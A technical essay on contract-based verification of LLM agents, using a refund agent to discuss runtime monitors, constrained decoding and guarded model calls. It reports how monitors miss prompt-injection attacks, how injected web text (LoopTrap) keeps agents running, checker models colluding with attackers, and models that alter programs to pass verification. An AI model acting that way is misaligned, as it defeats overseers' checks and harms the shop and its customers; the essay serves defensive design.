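Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies G. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest rule for a system of two components:

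```
if    <true> M2 <A>
and   <A> M1 <G>
then  <true> M1 with M2 <G>
```

M2 guarantees A in every environment, so every run of the whole system satisfies A. M1 guarantees G whenever A holds, so every run also satisfies G.

The rule is also complete, meaning that a suitable A exists whenever the whole system satisfies G. This holds because M2 itself can serve as the assumption, as *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) points out. If M2 is a language model, that would mean reasoning about its weights, so the engineer needs a much simpler assumption that is still strong enough to prove G.

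For the refund agent, M1 is the scaffold and M2 is the reviewer. The engineer adds one line after the second havoc:

```
assume verdict = Approve implies the policy allows a;
```

The scaffold pays only if the verdict is Approve, so the policy allows every payment it makes, and P6 follows. This proves the second premise. The first premise is that the reviewer behaves as assumed. That is a claim about a particular model, and nobody knows how to prove it. The shop has to support it with tests or, where code can check the answer, enforce it at run time.

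| Requirement | Holds with both calls arbitrary? | What it needs from the models |
|---|---|---|
| At most 100 paid per ticket (P1) | Yes | Nothing |
| No refund before a lookup (P2) | Yes | Nothing |
| No refund unless the reviewer approved that amount | Yes | Nothing |
| The policy allows every refund paid (P6) | No | The reviewer approves only allowed refunds |
| Every valid claim gets paid | No | The proposer requests the refund and the reviewer approves it |

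P6 does not depend on how the proposer behaves, so the shop can replace that model freely. But the reviewer must then be right about every possible proposal. If the reviewer also reads the proposer's justification, it must be right even when that justification is false and as persuasive as possible. This assumption about the reviewer is easier to defend if the reviewer sees only the amount and the record.

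The proposer can also keep trying. It has seven steps left after the lookup, and if each were an attempt with an independent 5% chance of a wrong approval, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be about 30%. Ciliberto and colleagues prevent such retries in an example where a travel agent may book only hotels that a model has rated at least 7 out of 10. The system records each rating and returns it whenever the agent asks again about the same hotel and evidence. The refund scaffold could likewise record one verdict per order, so that the proposer couldn't get a new verdict by changing the amount slightly.

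In that example, both parties also agree in advance to treat the rating model's verdict as true. The same agreement would turn P6 into the third row of the table, which holds for any model. The reviewer would still make just as many mistakes, but the shop would have agreed to accept them.

### When each part relies on the other

Suppose a separate ledger stores the ticket's remaining budget as an unsigned integer, a type that can't be negative. Subtracting 60 from 40 then wraps around to an enormous balance. The two components have these contracts:

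- The payer never pays more than the remaining budget, assuming that every ledger update so far was correct.
- The ledger makes every update correctly, assuming that no payment so far exceeded the remaining budget.

Each component's guarantee is the other's assumption. Neither guarantee is unconditional, so the plain rule doesn't apply. *Composing Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1993) examines the principle that would still let us conclude both guarantees. As Abadi and Lamport note, this reasoning is circular and not always valid, but it is valid here.

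What makes it work is the timing. In *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995), a contract means that, for every n, if the environment has kept the assumption through step n, the component keeps its guarantee through step n + 1. Let M1 and M2 be the two guarantees, both safety properties. The proof is by induction:

1. Both hold at the start, when there have been no payments or updates.
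2. Suppose both have held through step n. Because M2 has held that long, the payer keeps M1 through step n + 1. Because M1 has held that long, the ledger keeps M2 through step n + 1.
3. Both therefore hold through every step. A violation of a safety property would occur at some particular step, so there is none.

Each component must keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than the other does. If each had to keep it only as long as the other did, both could fail in the same step without either breaking its contract.

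In 1981, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy published a circular rule of this kind for processes that exchange messages, the first that Abadi and Lamport know of. In 1983, Cliff Jones developed assumption/guarantee specifications for programs that share memory.

The rule fails for liveness. In Abadi and Lamport's example, one process repeatedly performs c := d and the other repeatedly performs d := c, with both variables starting at 0. Each process keeps its own variable at 0 if the other does, and together they keep both at 0. Each process also eventually sets its variable to 1 if the other does, but neither variable ever becomes 1.

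The same thing can happen between two model calls. Suppose the proposer waits for the reviewer to list the evidence it needs, while the reviewer waits for a proposal before listing anything. Each will eventually send its message if the other does, but both wait forever. The last step of the induction fails because never sending a message isn't a failure that happens at any particular point in the run.

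The usual remedy is to order the obligations. In *TaDA Live* (2019), a logic for proving that concurrent programs terminate, each obligation has a layer, and a component may wait only for obligations in layers strictly below its own. In the refund agent, one of the two models must therefore send its message without waiting. The main theorem of *Composing Specifications* is somewhat less restrictive, since only the assumptions must be safety properties and the guarantees may include liveness. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each learning agent relies on all the others to meet their obligations, which is sound because every obligation is a safety formula.

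### When an assumption is false

Any run that breaks A satisfies the contract (A, G), whatever the component does. Logicians call this *vacuous* satisfaction. If the reviewer wrongly approves one refund on Monday morning, a contract that assumes an error-free reviewer requires nothing of the scaffold for the whole run, so the proof no longer protects the shop, even though it is still correct.

For this reason, each guarantee should have its own contract with the weakest assumption that suffices. Suppose an engineer instead proves P1, P2 and P6 together, all under the assumption about the reviewer. If a programmer then deleted the test `spent + a <= 100`, the verifier would still accept the program, because the policy also forbids paying more than 100 and an accurate reviewer would reject such a refund. But one wrong approval could then cost the shop 5,000.

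It also helps to state the assumption separately for each payment. Compare two versions of the contract for P6:

- If the reviewer is right every time, the policy allows every payment.
- For each payment, if the reviewer was right about it, the policy allows it.

The scaffold satisfies both, but the second is stronger. Under it, a wrong approval affects only the guarantee for that payment.

An assumption can also fail because of another component in the same system. Damera and colleagues study a simulated warehouse robot with a controller written by a language model. The robot's perception component reports people's positions accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A controller can meet its own specification and still turn too fast. Perception then satisfies its contract vacuously, because the contract assumes slow turning. Every component has met its specification, but the robot may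 still come too close to a worker. Unit tests that replace perception with an ideal stand-in can't reveal this, because the stand-in works at any turning speed.

A designer can compute a missing component's requirement from the contracts of the other components. This requirement, called the *quotient*, is the weakest one that still makes the whole system correct. For the refund agent's reviewer, it is weaker than "approve only allowed refunds". The reviewer may approve a forbidden refund of 5,000, because the scaffold will reject it anyway.

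### Assumptions that no environment can meet

Suppose the shop assumes that the reviewer approves a refund exactly when the goods arrived damaged. Two customers send identical complaints about identical orders, and one of them is lying. The reviewer gets the same information in both cases, so no reviewer, human or machine, can be guaranteed to answer both correctly, and a contract with this assumption is worthless. The shop could instead assume that the reviewer approves a refund only if the record shows a late delivery, a condition that depends only on what the reviewer can see.

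*Realizability* makes this idea precise. Abadi and Lamport describe a run as a game in which the environment and the system take turns adding steps. A specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. A realizable specification therefore can't require good behaviour from the environment. For instance, the designer of a keyboard system may assume that users press one key at a time, but the system can't make them.

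Abadi and Lamport suggest a similar condition for assumptions, with the roles reversed. As long as the environment has not yet broken the safety part of the assumption, it should have a strategy for satisfying the whole assumption, whatever the system does. Otherwise the system could satisfy its contract by making the assumption false. For example, a scaffold that assumes the reviewer will answer within a minute could send 10,000 requests at once, too many to answer in time, and the contract would then require nothing more of the scaffold.

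### Monitoring contracts while an agent runs

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, present ContrAgent, a tool that checks contracts against an agent's tool calls. Engineers write the assumption and the guarantee in a version of linear temporal logic for finite traces. The formulas combine simple tests, such as whether the agent called a certain tool or how large an amount was. The assumption may mention only things the environment decides, such as tool results, user input and permissions. After each event, ContrAgent gives every contract one of three values:

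- **IDLE**: the assumption has failed, and nothing that happens later can repair it.
- **FAIL**: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, but the assumption hasn't.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has failed beyond repair.

An ordinary true-or-false check would count an IDLE contract as satisfied, so the separate IDLE value shows when a contract is satisfied only vacuously. In one example, the guarantee requires approval before a refund and limits the refund to $42. When the agent requests $50 after approval, the contract becomes FAIL and ContrAgent blocks the call. If a guarantee requires a confirmation after each refund, the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends, and becomes FAIL if the confirmation never came.

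ContrAgent can also score finished traces, but its definition can miss violations. A contract is IDLE if the trace breaks the assumption at any point, so an agent that makes a forbidden refund at step 3 avoids FAIL if the environment breaks the assumption at step 10. Abadi and Lamport's stricter reading, in which the guarantee must outlast the assumption, would count this as a violation. Damera and colleagues also avoid the problem, by counting a failure against a component if its assumption had held up to that moment. The problem does not affect live blocking, because ContrAgent stops the refund at step 3.

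Xiao and colleagues tested live blocking on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent's model:

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, the prompt's blocking rate fell to 45% while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%, as one would expect, since its check doesn't depend on the agent's model. However, task completion under ContrAgent fell to 68%.

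The contracts protect only against violations that their rules cover. In recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, they caught about 75% of the unsafe runs, and Xiao and colleagues attribute the rest to missing rules. In recorded prompt-injection attacks on 22 models, ContrAgent reduced the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call, so a monitor of tool calls could not have blocked them.

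ContrAgent checks each contract separately, and Xiao and colleagues leave combining contracts across several agents to future work. Dantas and colleagues list assume-guarantee contracts between language-model agents as an open challenge. The rules for combining contracts are decades old, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work for agents.

### Are strict contracts too brittle?

A reviewer that handles enough tickets will almost certainly approve a forbidden refund, so the strict assumption behind P6 is probably false. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that this makes strict contracts unsuitable for language-model agents. They propose two alternatives. Under a *probabilistic contract*, if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds with at least a stated probability. Under a *robust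 contract*, a small violation of the assumption weakens the guarantee by at most a proportional amount. Robust contracts need a measure of how far one behaviour is from another, and Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a suitable measure for the meaning of language.

Their architecture has three layers. The first checks a plan against the user's intent and the rules, the second checks that the system is certified for its current surroundings, and the third controls the actions themselves. Each layer guarantees what the next one assumes, as in the plain rule. If the layers fail with probabilities of at most 1%, 2% and 3%, the whole system fails with a probability of at most 6%, even if the failures are related. The exact probability that the whole system succeeds is the product of each layer's probability of success given that the earlier layers succeeded.

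Another of their bounds is wrong. It tries to improve on the simple sum by adding back the probability that each pair of layers fails together. Suppose all three layers fail together 1% of the time and never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the bound says it is safe with probability at least

```
0.99 + 0.99 + 0.99 - 2 + 3 × 0.01 = 1.00
```

The corrected formula subtracts the probability that all three layers fail at once. The error matters in practice because layers that rely on the same language model may well fail together.

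The main objection from the adversarial side is that a failure probability assumes a stable distribution of model behaviour. Bensalem and colleagues accept part of this, saying that engineers must estimate the probabilities again whenever the model changes, and that standard statistical bounds don't apply directly because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones. An attacker makes the problem worse. If tests find that the reviewer approves 1% of forbidden refunds, and the shop receives 500 such proposals a month, it would expect about five wrong payments. But if one customer finds a wording that always works and shares it, all 500 could succeed.

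Despite this objection, havoc can't be used for P6, because a proof against an arbitrary reviewer can't establish P6. Bensalem and colleagues agree that a yes-or-no guarantee is preferable where one is achievable. The shop can use both, with a strict proof of P1 and a measured error rate for P6. Even if the attack succeeds on all 500 tickets, the cap limits the loss to 50,000. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) combines two similar parts in a single bound on an agent's unauthorised irreversible actions. One part comes from fixed rules and holds even if the model that checks the agent colludes with the attacker. The other depends on how often that model detects an attack.

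## How do constrained decoding and output checks turn assumptions into guarantees?

The shop can only estimate how often its reviewer approves a forbidden refund, because no code can test whether a refund fits a policy written in prose. Other assumptions about a model are easy to test. Suppose the payment code relies on this condition on the amount a that the model returns:

```
C(a):   0 <= a <= 100 - spent
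```

The engineer can assume the condition, or check it and pay nothing if it fails:

```
havoc a;  assume C(a)
havoc a;  if not C(a): a := 0
```

By the rules for havoc and assume, the assuming version guarantees a goal Q in exactly those states where

```
for all v:   C(v) implies Q with v for a
```

The checking version also has to reach the goal when the test fails:

```
for all v:   C(v) implies Q with v for a,
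             and not C(v) implies Q with 0 for a
```

Let Q be spent + a ≤ 100. The assuming version guarantees Q in every state, even when spent is 150. In that state no amount satisfies C, so the assumption rules out every run and leaves nothing to prove. The checking version guarantees Q only if spent ≤ 100, because some amounts, such as −1, always fail the test and lead to the fallback value 0. The loop's invariant already ensures that spent ≤ 100.

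In any state where 0 satisfies C, the two preconditions are the same, because the version that assumes C already requires Q to hold when v = 0, which is the fallback value. The value 0 satisfies C in every state the refund loop can reach, so anything the engineer could prove by assuming C can still be proved with the check.

The two versions behave differently when a real model replaces the havoc. In the assuming version, the call a := f(h) replaces both the havoc and the assume statement, because no computer can execute an assume statement. If f(h) is 5000, Q fails, although the proof was correct. In the checking version, the call replaces only the havoc and the test stays in the program, so the real program refines the verified one, whatever f is.

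Software can enforce such a condition while the model is still writing or after it has finished.

### Masking tokens

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token. *Constrained decoding* prevents it from drawing a token that would break the required format. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) describes how the decoder sets the score of each such token to minus infinity before the draw, which gives the token a probability of zero. The remaining tokens share the full probability in the same proportions as before.

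The decoder has to determine which tokens would break the format. Developers usually describe the format as a JSON schema, which lists the fields of an object and their types. In a common method outlined in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the software converts the schema into a regular expression and then into a finite automaton, and works out once, for each state, which tokens may come next. During generation it only has to look up the current state. Formats with unlimited nesting need a context-free grammar and a parser with a stack.

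Suppose the refund agent's model must write an object such as `{"refund":60}`, with a whole number from 1 to 100. The automaton allows the following:

| Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| `{"refund":` | a digit from 1 to 9 |
| `{"refund":6` | any digit, or `}` |
| `{"refund":10` | `0` or `}` |
| `{"refund":60` | `}` |
| `{"refund":60}` | the end of the answer |

Suppose that after the colon the model gives the minus sign a probability of 0.90, the digit 5 0.06 and the digit 6 0.04. The mask removes the minus sign, which raises the digits' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4. The model now always writes a positive amount, although without the mask it would have written a negative one 90% of the time.

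The mask allows a token only if some valid object begins with the text so far plus that token, so by induction the model can always complete what it has written into a valid object. The model can end its answer only when the object is complete, so any answer that the model itself ends is valid. This holds for every model because the argument doesn't depend on the weights. An engineer who uses such a decoder may assume in the proof that a finished answer fits the schema, but the proof then relies on the decoder being correct.

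Constrained decoding is harder to implement because tokens don't line up with the symbols of a grammar. A vocabulary may contain `60`, `600` and `0}` as single tokens. After `{"refund":` the mask must allow `60` and block `600`. After `{"refund":6` it must allow `0}`, which finishes the number and closes the object. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) identifies this *token misalignment* as the main source of complexity in constrained decoding tools. A crude decoder might force the model to write 60 as two separate digits, a token sequence the model rarely produces. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) reports that misalignment can significantly reduce accuracy on the task.

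### Answers that still break the schema

The induction requires a mask that allows a token only if the object can still be completed validly. Suppose the only valid refunds are 30, 60 and 90, and a simpler decoder blocks a token only if it causes an immediate error. This decoder lets the model write a 4, after which no token leads to a valid amount. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that the simpler method relies on there always being a permitted next token. If there isn't one, the decoder has to backtrack.

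Even an exact mask can't ensure that the model finishes its answer. If the answer reaches its length limit at `{"refund":10`, the object is incomplete. A model can also keep writing permitted tokens that add nothing. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, warns that in its older JSON mode a model without clear instructions may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) describes masking as a guarantee about the decoding procedure, which doesn't cover termination or meaning.

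Refusals are another exception. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a refusal takes precedence over the schema but still arrives with status code 200, which normally means success. A scaffold that checks only the status code would try to parse the refusal as an action. OpenAI reports refusals in a separate field.

According to Anthropic's guide, even when a schema restricts a field to fixed strings, Claude may also return one of them with different capitalization, and nothing in the response indicates this. Suppose the reviewer must answer "Allow refund" or "Deny refund", and the scaffold pays unless the answer equals "Deny refund". The answer "Deny Refund" would then release the money. The scaffold should instead pay only if the answer equals "Allow refund", so that any unexpected answer blocks the refund.

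Providers also differ in which conditions they enforce. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values for numbers, at least for models that a customer hasn't fine-tuned, but Anthropic doesn't. Most helper functions in Anthropic's client libraries move these limits from the schema to the field's description, which the model can read but the decoder ignores. Only some helpers then check the finished answer against the original limits. If the shop limits refunds to between 1 and 100, the same limit in its code is a check with one helper and only an assumption with another.

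A provider may also reject a schema. *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and counted 245 genuine rejections, 132 due to size or compilation limits and 103 due to unsupported features. The test script then repeated the request in a plain JSON mode that doesn't enforce the schema. That is reasonable in a benchmark, but a scaffold that did the same would silently lose the guarantee that its output matches the schema.

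A grammar can also forbid output that the agent needs. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes agents that request tools by writing special tags. While a JSON grammar is active, the model can't write those tags, so it can't call any tools. The refund agent would then satisfy P1 and P2 only because it could never look up an order. Anthropic avoids this by applying the grammar to the model's direct answer but not to its tool calls.

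### Measured compliance

In *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected 9,558 schemas that developers use and tested how well decoders enforce them. They recorded how many schemas each decoder accepted and how many of those it produced a valid answer for. The table shows the results for simple function calls and for large GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

| Decoder | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid |
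|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 97% | 61% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 41% |
| Outlines | 99% | 96% | 47% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 100% | 9% | 100% |

The open-source decoders all ran with the same small Llama model, so OpenAI's row isn't directly comparable with theirs. Even so, it shows that OpenAI rejected most large schemas and enforced the few it accepted.

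Some of the failures are harmless to a proof. Outlines failed mainly because it ran out of time, and a scaffold can treat a timeout as a rejected answer. A decoder that permits invalid answers is more dangerous. On a separate official test suite with 45 categories of schema features, Geng and colleagues found that XGrammar permitted invalid objects in 38 categories and Guidance in one. These results are for early-2025 versions, but they show that "uses constrained decoding" is too vague a premise for a proof. The scaffold can remove the decoder from the trusted base by validating each finished answer against the schema itself, which takes very little time. The decoder then serves only to make valid answers more common.

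Output that fits a schema can still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text into a given schema. GPT-5.4 complied with the schema in 99.97% of cases but got every value right in only about 49%. The best model got 83.0% of individual values right. The scoring is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American", and one of the models came from the researchers' company. Neither point affects the gap between schema compliance and correct values, which was large for every model.

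Singh and colleagues also switched on the providers' schema enforcement for three models working from 115 meeting transcripts. The share of correct values changed by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. Compliance rose by almost 10 points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4. The paper doesn't explain the fall, but answers that reached the 2,048-token limit may be part of the reason.

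### Distorted probabilities

Masking changes how often a model gives each valid answer. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar accepts a string that starts with 0 only if the other digits are 0 too. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. But the mask permits either first digit, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then forces four more zeros, which gives 00000 a probability of 1/2.

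To avoid this, the decoder would have to compute the total probability of all valid continuations at each step, which is generally impractical according to *GrammarRL* (2026). Drawing complete answers independently until one is valid gives the right proportions, but it may take many draws.

The proof of P1 covers every valid answer, however likely, so distortion can't affect it. But distortion can affect measurements, so if the shop estimated its reviewer's error rate without a schema and then switched one on, the old estimate might no longer hold.

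Results differ on whether constraints make answers less accurate. Singh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tam and colleagues, *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which found that required formats such as JSON weaken a model's reasoning. Geng and colleagues reused that study's reasoning tasks with Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly small gains. On school mathematics, the model scored 80.1% without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them. Their format let the model write out its reasoning before the answer. They also mention a reply to Tam and colleagues that attributes the earlier decline to poor prompts and schemas. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that on 99 JSON tasks, a grammar made from the task's own schema worked better than a general JSON grammar, which worked better than no grammar.

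### Guarded calls

A grammar can't express every condition that a program can test, and masking requires control over the model's sampling. The SEVerA system of Banerjee and colleagues therefore checks finished answers. In SEVerA, one language model, the planner, writes agent programs in Dafny, and those programs call other models. Every such call must go through a guard, which works like this:

```
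errors := none
repeat up to K times:
    y := model call on the inputs and errors
    if C(inputs, y): return y
    errors := the parts of C that y failed
return fallback(inputs, y)
```

The planner also writes the condition C and the fallback for each call. Dafny must prove that the fallback terminates and always satisfies C whenever the call's precondition holds. C may combine any functions the program can evaluate, but it can't contain "for all" or "there exists", so the guard can compute whether C holds for a particular answer.

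A guarded call satisfies C because the value it returns has either passed the test or come from the fallback, and the loop ends after at most K attempts. This proof holds for every setting of the model's parameters, so it still applies after further training. The rest of the agent's proof can treat the guarded call as "havoc y; assume C(y)", because the assumption has already been proved for the guard.

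One of their examples is boundedParam, which asks a small neural network for a number between l and u. Its precondition is l ≤ u, and its fallback moves an unsuitable answer y to the nearest end of the interval:

```
min(max(l, y), u)
```

The result is at most u because of the min. It is at least l because max(l, y) and u are both at least l. The precondition is necessary, since with l = 5 and u = 3 the formula gives 3, which is below l.

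SEVerA used this component to recover an unknown formula from noisy data. The true formula was √(1.23x) for positive x. The only prior knowledge was that the result is at least x^0.8 for x up to 1, and at least √x for larger x. Dafny rejected a candidate of the form ax + b with a and b between 0 and 1, because both could be 0, which would violate these bounds. It accepted a·x^d with a between 1 and 1.5 and d between 0.5 and 0.8. For x up to 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger power, so x^d is at least x^0.8. For larger x, x^d is at least √x. Multiplying by a, which is at least 1, preserves both bounds. Training could then set a and d to any values in their intervals, and it produced 1.11 and 0.503, very close to the true formula.

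The other example, dafnyAnnotate, asks a language model to add loop invariants and similar annotations to a Dafny program so that it verifies. Models sometimes change the program itself instead of only annotating it, for example by giving a variable a different initial value. The condition C therefore requires that the answer is a well-formed program and that it differs from the original only in its annotations. If all attempts fail, the fallback returns the original program, which meets the second requirement because it is unchanged.

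C can't require the annotated program to pass verification, because the planner would then need a fallback that finds working annotations for every program. A guarded call can guarantee only what ordinary code can always achieve without the model. The refund agent can therefore guarantee staying within the cap, because a refund of zero is always within it, but it can't guarantee paying the right amount.

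### Results and assumptions

Banerjee and colleagues allowed five attempts per call and compared SEVerA with earlier methods. HumanEvalDafny consists of annotation tasks like the one above. In GSM-Symbolic, the task is to write formulas that solve school mathematics problems, and the baseline is CRANE, a constrained-decoding method. The airline tasks from τ²-bench are customer-service conversations in which the agent must follow a policy, and the baseline is Agent-C, which checks each tool call.

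| Tasks | Model | Solved by SEVerA | Solved by baseline | Baseline's violations | SEVerA's use of the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEvalDafny | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0% | 86.9% | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| GSM-Symbolic | Qwen3-8B | 66.0% | 44.7% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| τ²-bench airline | Qwen3-8B | 52.6% | 39.4% | 0% | 21.6% |

SEVerA violated no constraints on any task. This follows from the theorem, so the result mainly confirms that the implementation matches the theory. Qwen3-8B without safeguards broke the airline's policy in 68.4% of conversations. CRANE, which uses constrained decoding, had a violation rate of 2.1%. It ensures only that each partial answer could still become valid, so the final answer may not be.

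The differences in solved tasks are less certain. At most 40 airline tasks and 50 mathematics problems remained for testing, so SEVerA's leads are about five tasks and ten problems. On GSM-Symbolic, SEVerA also fine-tuned its model. Without fine-tuning, it solved 53.2%, which is a fairer comparison with CRANE's 44.7%.

The error messages seem to help. When Banerjee and colleagues removed them on HumanEvalDafny, so that each attempt started from scratch, the share of tasks solved fell from 97.0% to 88.8% and use of the fallback rose from 5.1% to 9.1%. The fallback keeps an agent safe, but on its own it solved only 5.4% of the airline tasks.

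The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Banerjee and colleagues assume that every library function does what its contract says, always terminates and is *pure*, meaning that its result depends only on its inputs and it changes nothing else. They also assume that the axioms about these functions that they give the verifier are true, and that Dafny translates the verified program into Python correctly.

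Such a fact can easily be wrong. According to one printed axiom, for every real x up to 1, a larger exponent never gives a larger power. This is false for x = −2, since (−2)¹ is −2 and (−2)² is 4. The axiom may have been meant only for positive x, and the proof of the program for the unknown formula still holds because that program computes powers only of positive numbers. But a verifier will use a false axiom wherever it applies, so another program could pass because of it.

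### The limits of a check

A check can establish only what a program can compute from the answer and the scaffold's data. For the refund agent, a check can establish whether an amount fits the remaining budget and whether an order belongs to the customer, but not whether the goods arrived damaged, because the answer and the database don't contain enough information to determine that.

The scaffold can check more if the model supplies evidence. Finding annotations that make a program verify is hard, but Dafny can check the ones a model proposes. Similarly, the scaffold could require the model to name the line of the delivery record that justifies a refund, then confirm that the line exists and contains the code for damaged goods. If the model names no suitable line, the scaffold pays nothing. This guarantees that the record contains such an entry whenever the scaffold pays a refund, though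 the entry may be mistaken.

The checker also has to be correct. Banerjee and colleagues mention earlier tools that compared programs as plain text and missed some of the changes that cheating models had made. If the guard used such a tool, every answer would still pass the check and the proof would still go through, but some of the returned programs would differ from the originals. An overly strict check does less harm because it only sends more answers to the fallback.

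Using another language model as the checker doesn't remove these limits, because a proof has to treat the checker's verdict as another havoc, just as it does the verdict of the refund agent's reviewer.

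## How can termination and task completion be recovered?

P4, the requirement that every ticket is eventually closed, fails for an arbitrary model because the model can answer every call with Lookup(17) until the eight steps run out. Without the step limit, these answers would keep the loop running forever.

Three goals are easy to confuse: the loop should stop, the ticket should reach an acceptable end, and the customer should get the right result. A scaffold that closes every ticket unread achieves the first two but not the third. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) illustrates liveness with the property that a user who submits a request eventually gets a final response. Read literally, this property would be satisfied by an apology. An engineer can prove that the first two goals are met for every model,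 but proving anything beyond them requires an assumption about the model.

### Counting steps

A *ranking function* is the decreasing quantity used to prove that a loop stops. For the refund loop, it is `8 − steps`, which limits the loop to eight rounds for every model. The proof assumes only that each call returns or times out and can't change `steps`.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) proves the same result for a loop in which one model writes drafts and another criticises them. The loop can stop early, for example when the drafts barely change in meaning for two rounds in a row. But it also has a limit on rounds that always applies, so it stops even if an adversary picks the drafts. An earlier version of the project claimed that the drafts always converge to a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew that claim because nobody has shown that revision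 by a language model brings different drafts closer together by a fixed factor.

A limit on rounds does not guarantee quality. On Shrivastava's 60 test questions, stopping after one round scored slightly higher than stopping after six, though the difference could be chance. Picking the best-scoring round for each question in hindsight would have raised the score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gain probably comes from picking rounds that a noisy judge overrated.

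### Loops without a working limit

A counter helps only if every repetition passes through it. Suppose the refund scaffold handles unreadable answers by asking again within the same round:

```
repeat:
    action := model call on the history so far
until action is not Invalid
```

This inner loop never changes steps, so a model that always returns Invalid keeps it running forever, although the program has a step limit.

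Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for such mistakes in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub. Their tool turns each project into a graph of model calls, tool calls and transitions between agents, finds the cycles and checks whether a limit covers each one. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, so the tool treats the model's choices as demonic. Many cycles don't look like loops in the source code, because a framework such as LangGraph creates them from a list of nodes and edges.

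The search produced 340 candidates. A language model reduced these to 74, and the researchers confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects by reading the code. The most common were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty answer, the scaffold adds a request for "a real output" to the conversation and queries the model again, with no limit on how often. The 47 projects are 0.7% of the sample, but the tool may have missed others. Hou and colleagues counted loops that lack a limit, whether or not anyone had seen an agent run forever.

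To repair the refund scaffold, the engineer can allow three tries per round and use the pair (8 − steps, 3 − tries) as the ranking, comparing the first number before the second. Each retry lowers the second number, and each new round lowers the first, so the scaffold makes at most 24 calls. Nested limits multiply, so three nested loops of ten rounds each allow 1,000 calls. One budget shared by all the loops is easier to control. The counters must also survive a crash. If a supervisor program restarts the ticket with steps at 0, the ranking goes back up, and a ticket that crashes the scaffold every time never ends.

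An attacker may also keep an agent running. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed that text in a web page or document can keep an agent from judging its task finished. Across eight agents and 60 tasks, the attacks multiplied the number of steps by 3.57 on average and by 25 in the worst case. In a preliminary study with simpler attacks, agents resisted better on tasks with a checkable answer than on open-ended ones. A customer who tried this on the refund agent could waste at most eight steps.

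### An end that the model can't prevent

When the loop runs out of steps, the scaffold can finish the ticket itself:

```
if open:
    send the ticket, its history and the amount paid to a person
    open := false
```

After at most eight rounds, every ticket is either closed or in a person's queue, whatever the model returned. If the shop counts a handover as an end, this proves P4 for every model. The engineer verifies the handover like any other fallback.

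The proof still assumes that the computer keeps running. In *Progress, Justness and Fairness*, van Glabbeek and Höfner (2018) call this assumption *progress*, meaning that a system that can take a step eventually takes one. They point out that no interesting liveness property holds without it. A permanent power cut can therefore break P4, though not P1.

The scaffold must also leave the ticket in a valid state. Suppose the shop requires a confirmation after every refund, and the model requests a refund in the eighth round. The model has no steps left to write the confirmation, so the scaffold has to send it. Staff time is also limited. A customer who can make the model waste its steps can push tickets into the staff queue, and the proof doesn't cover whether anyone handles them.

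### Assuming that the model eventually cooperates

Suppose the shop wants the model itself to close tickets and removes the step limit. It then has to assume that the model won't withhold Done forever. This is a *fairness assumption*, and there are two standard versions. In linear temporal logic, F G p means that p holds permanently from some point on, and G F p means that p holds infinitely often. For an action a, the two versions are

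```
weak fairness:     F G (a is possible)  implies  G F (a happens)
strong fairness:   G F (a is possible)  implies  G F (a happens)
```

Weak fairness applies only if the action stays possible without interruption. Strong fairness applies even if it keeps becoming impossible and then possible again.

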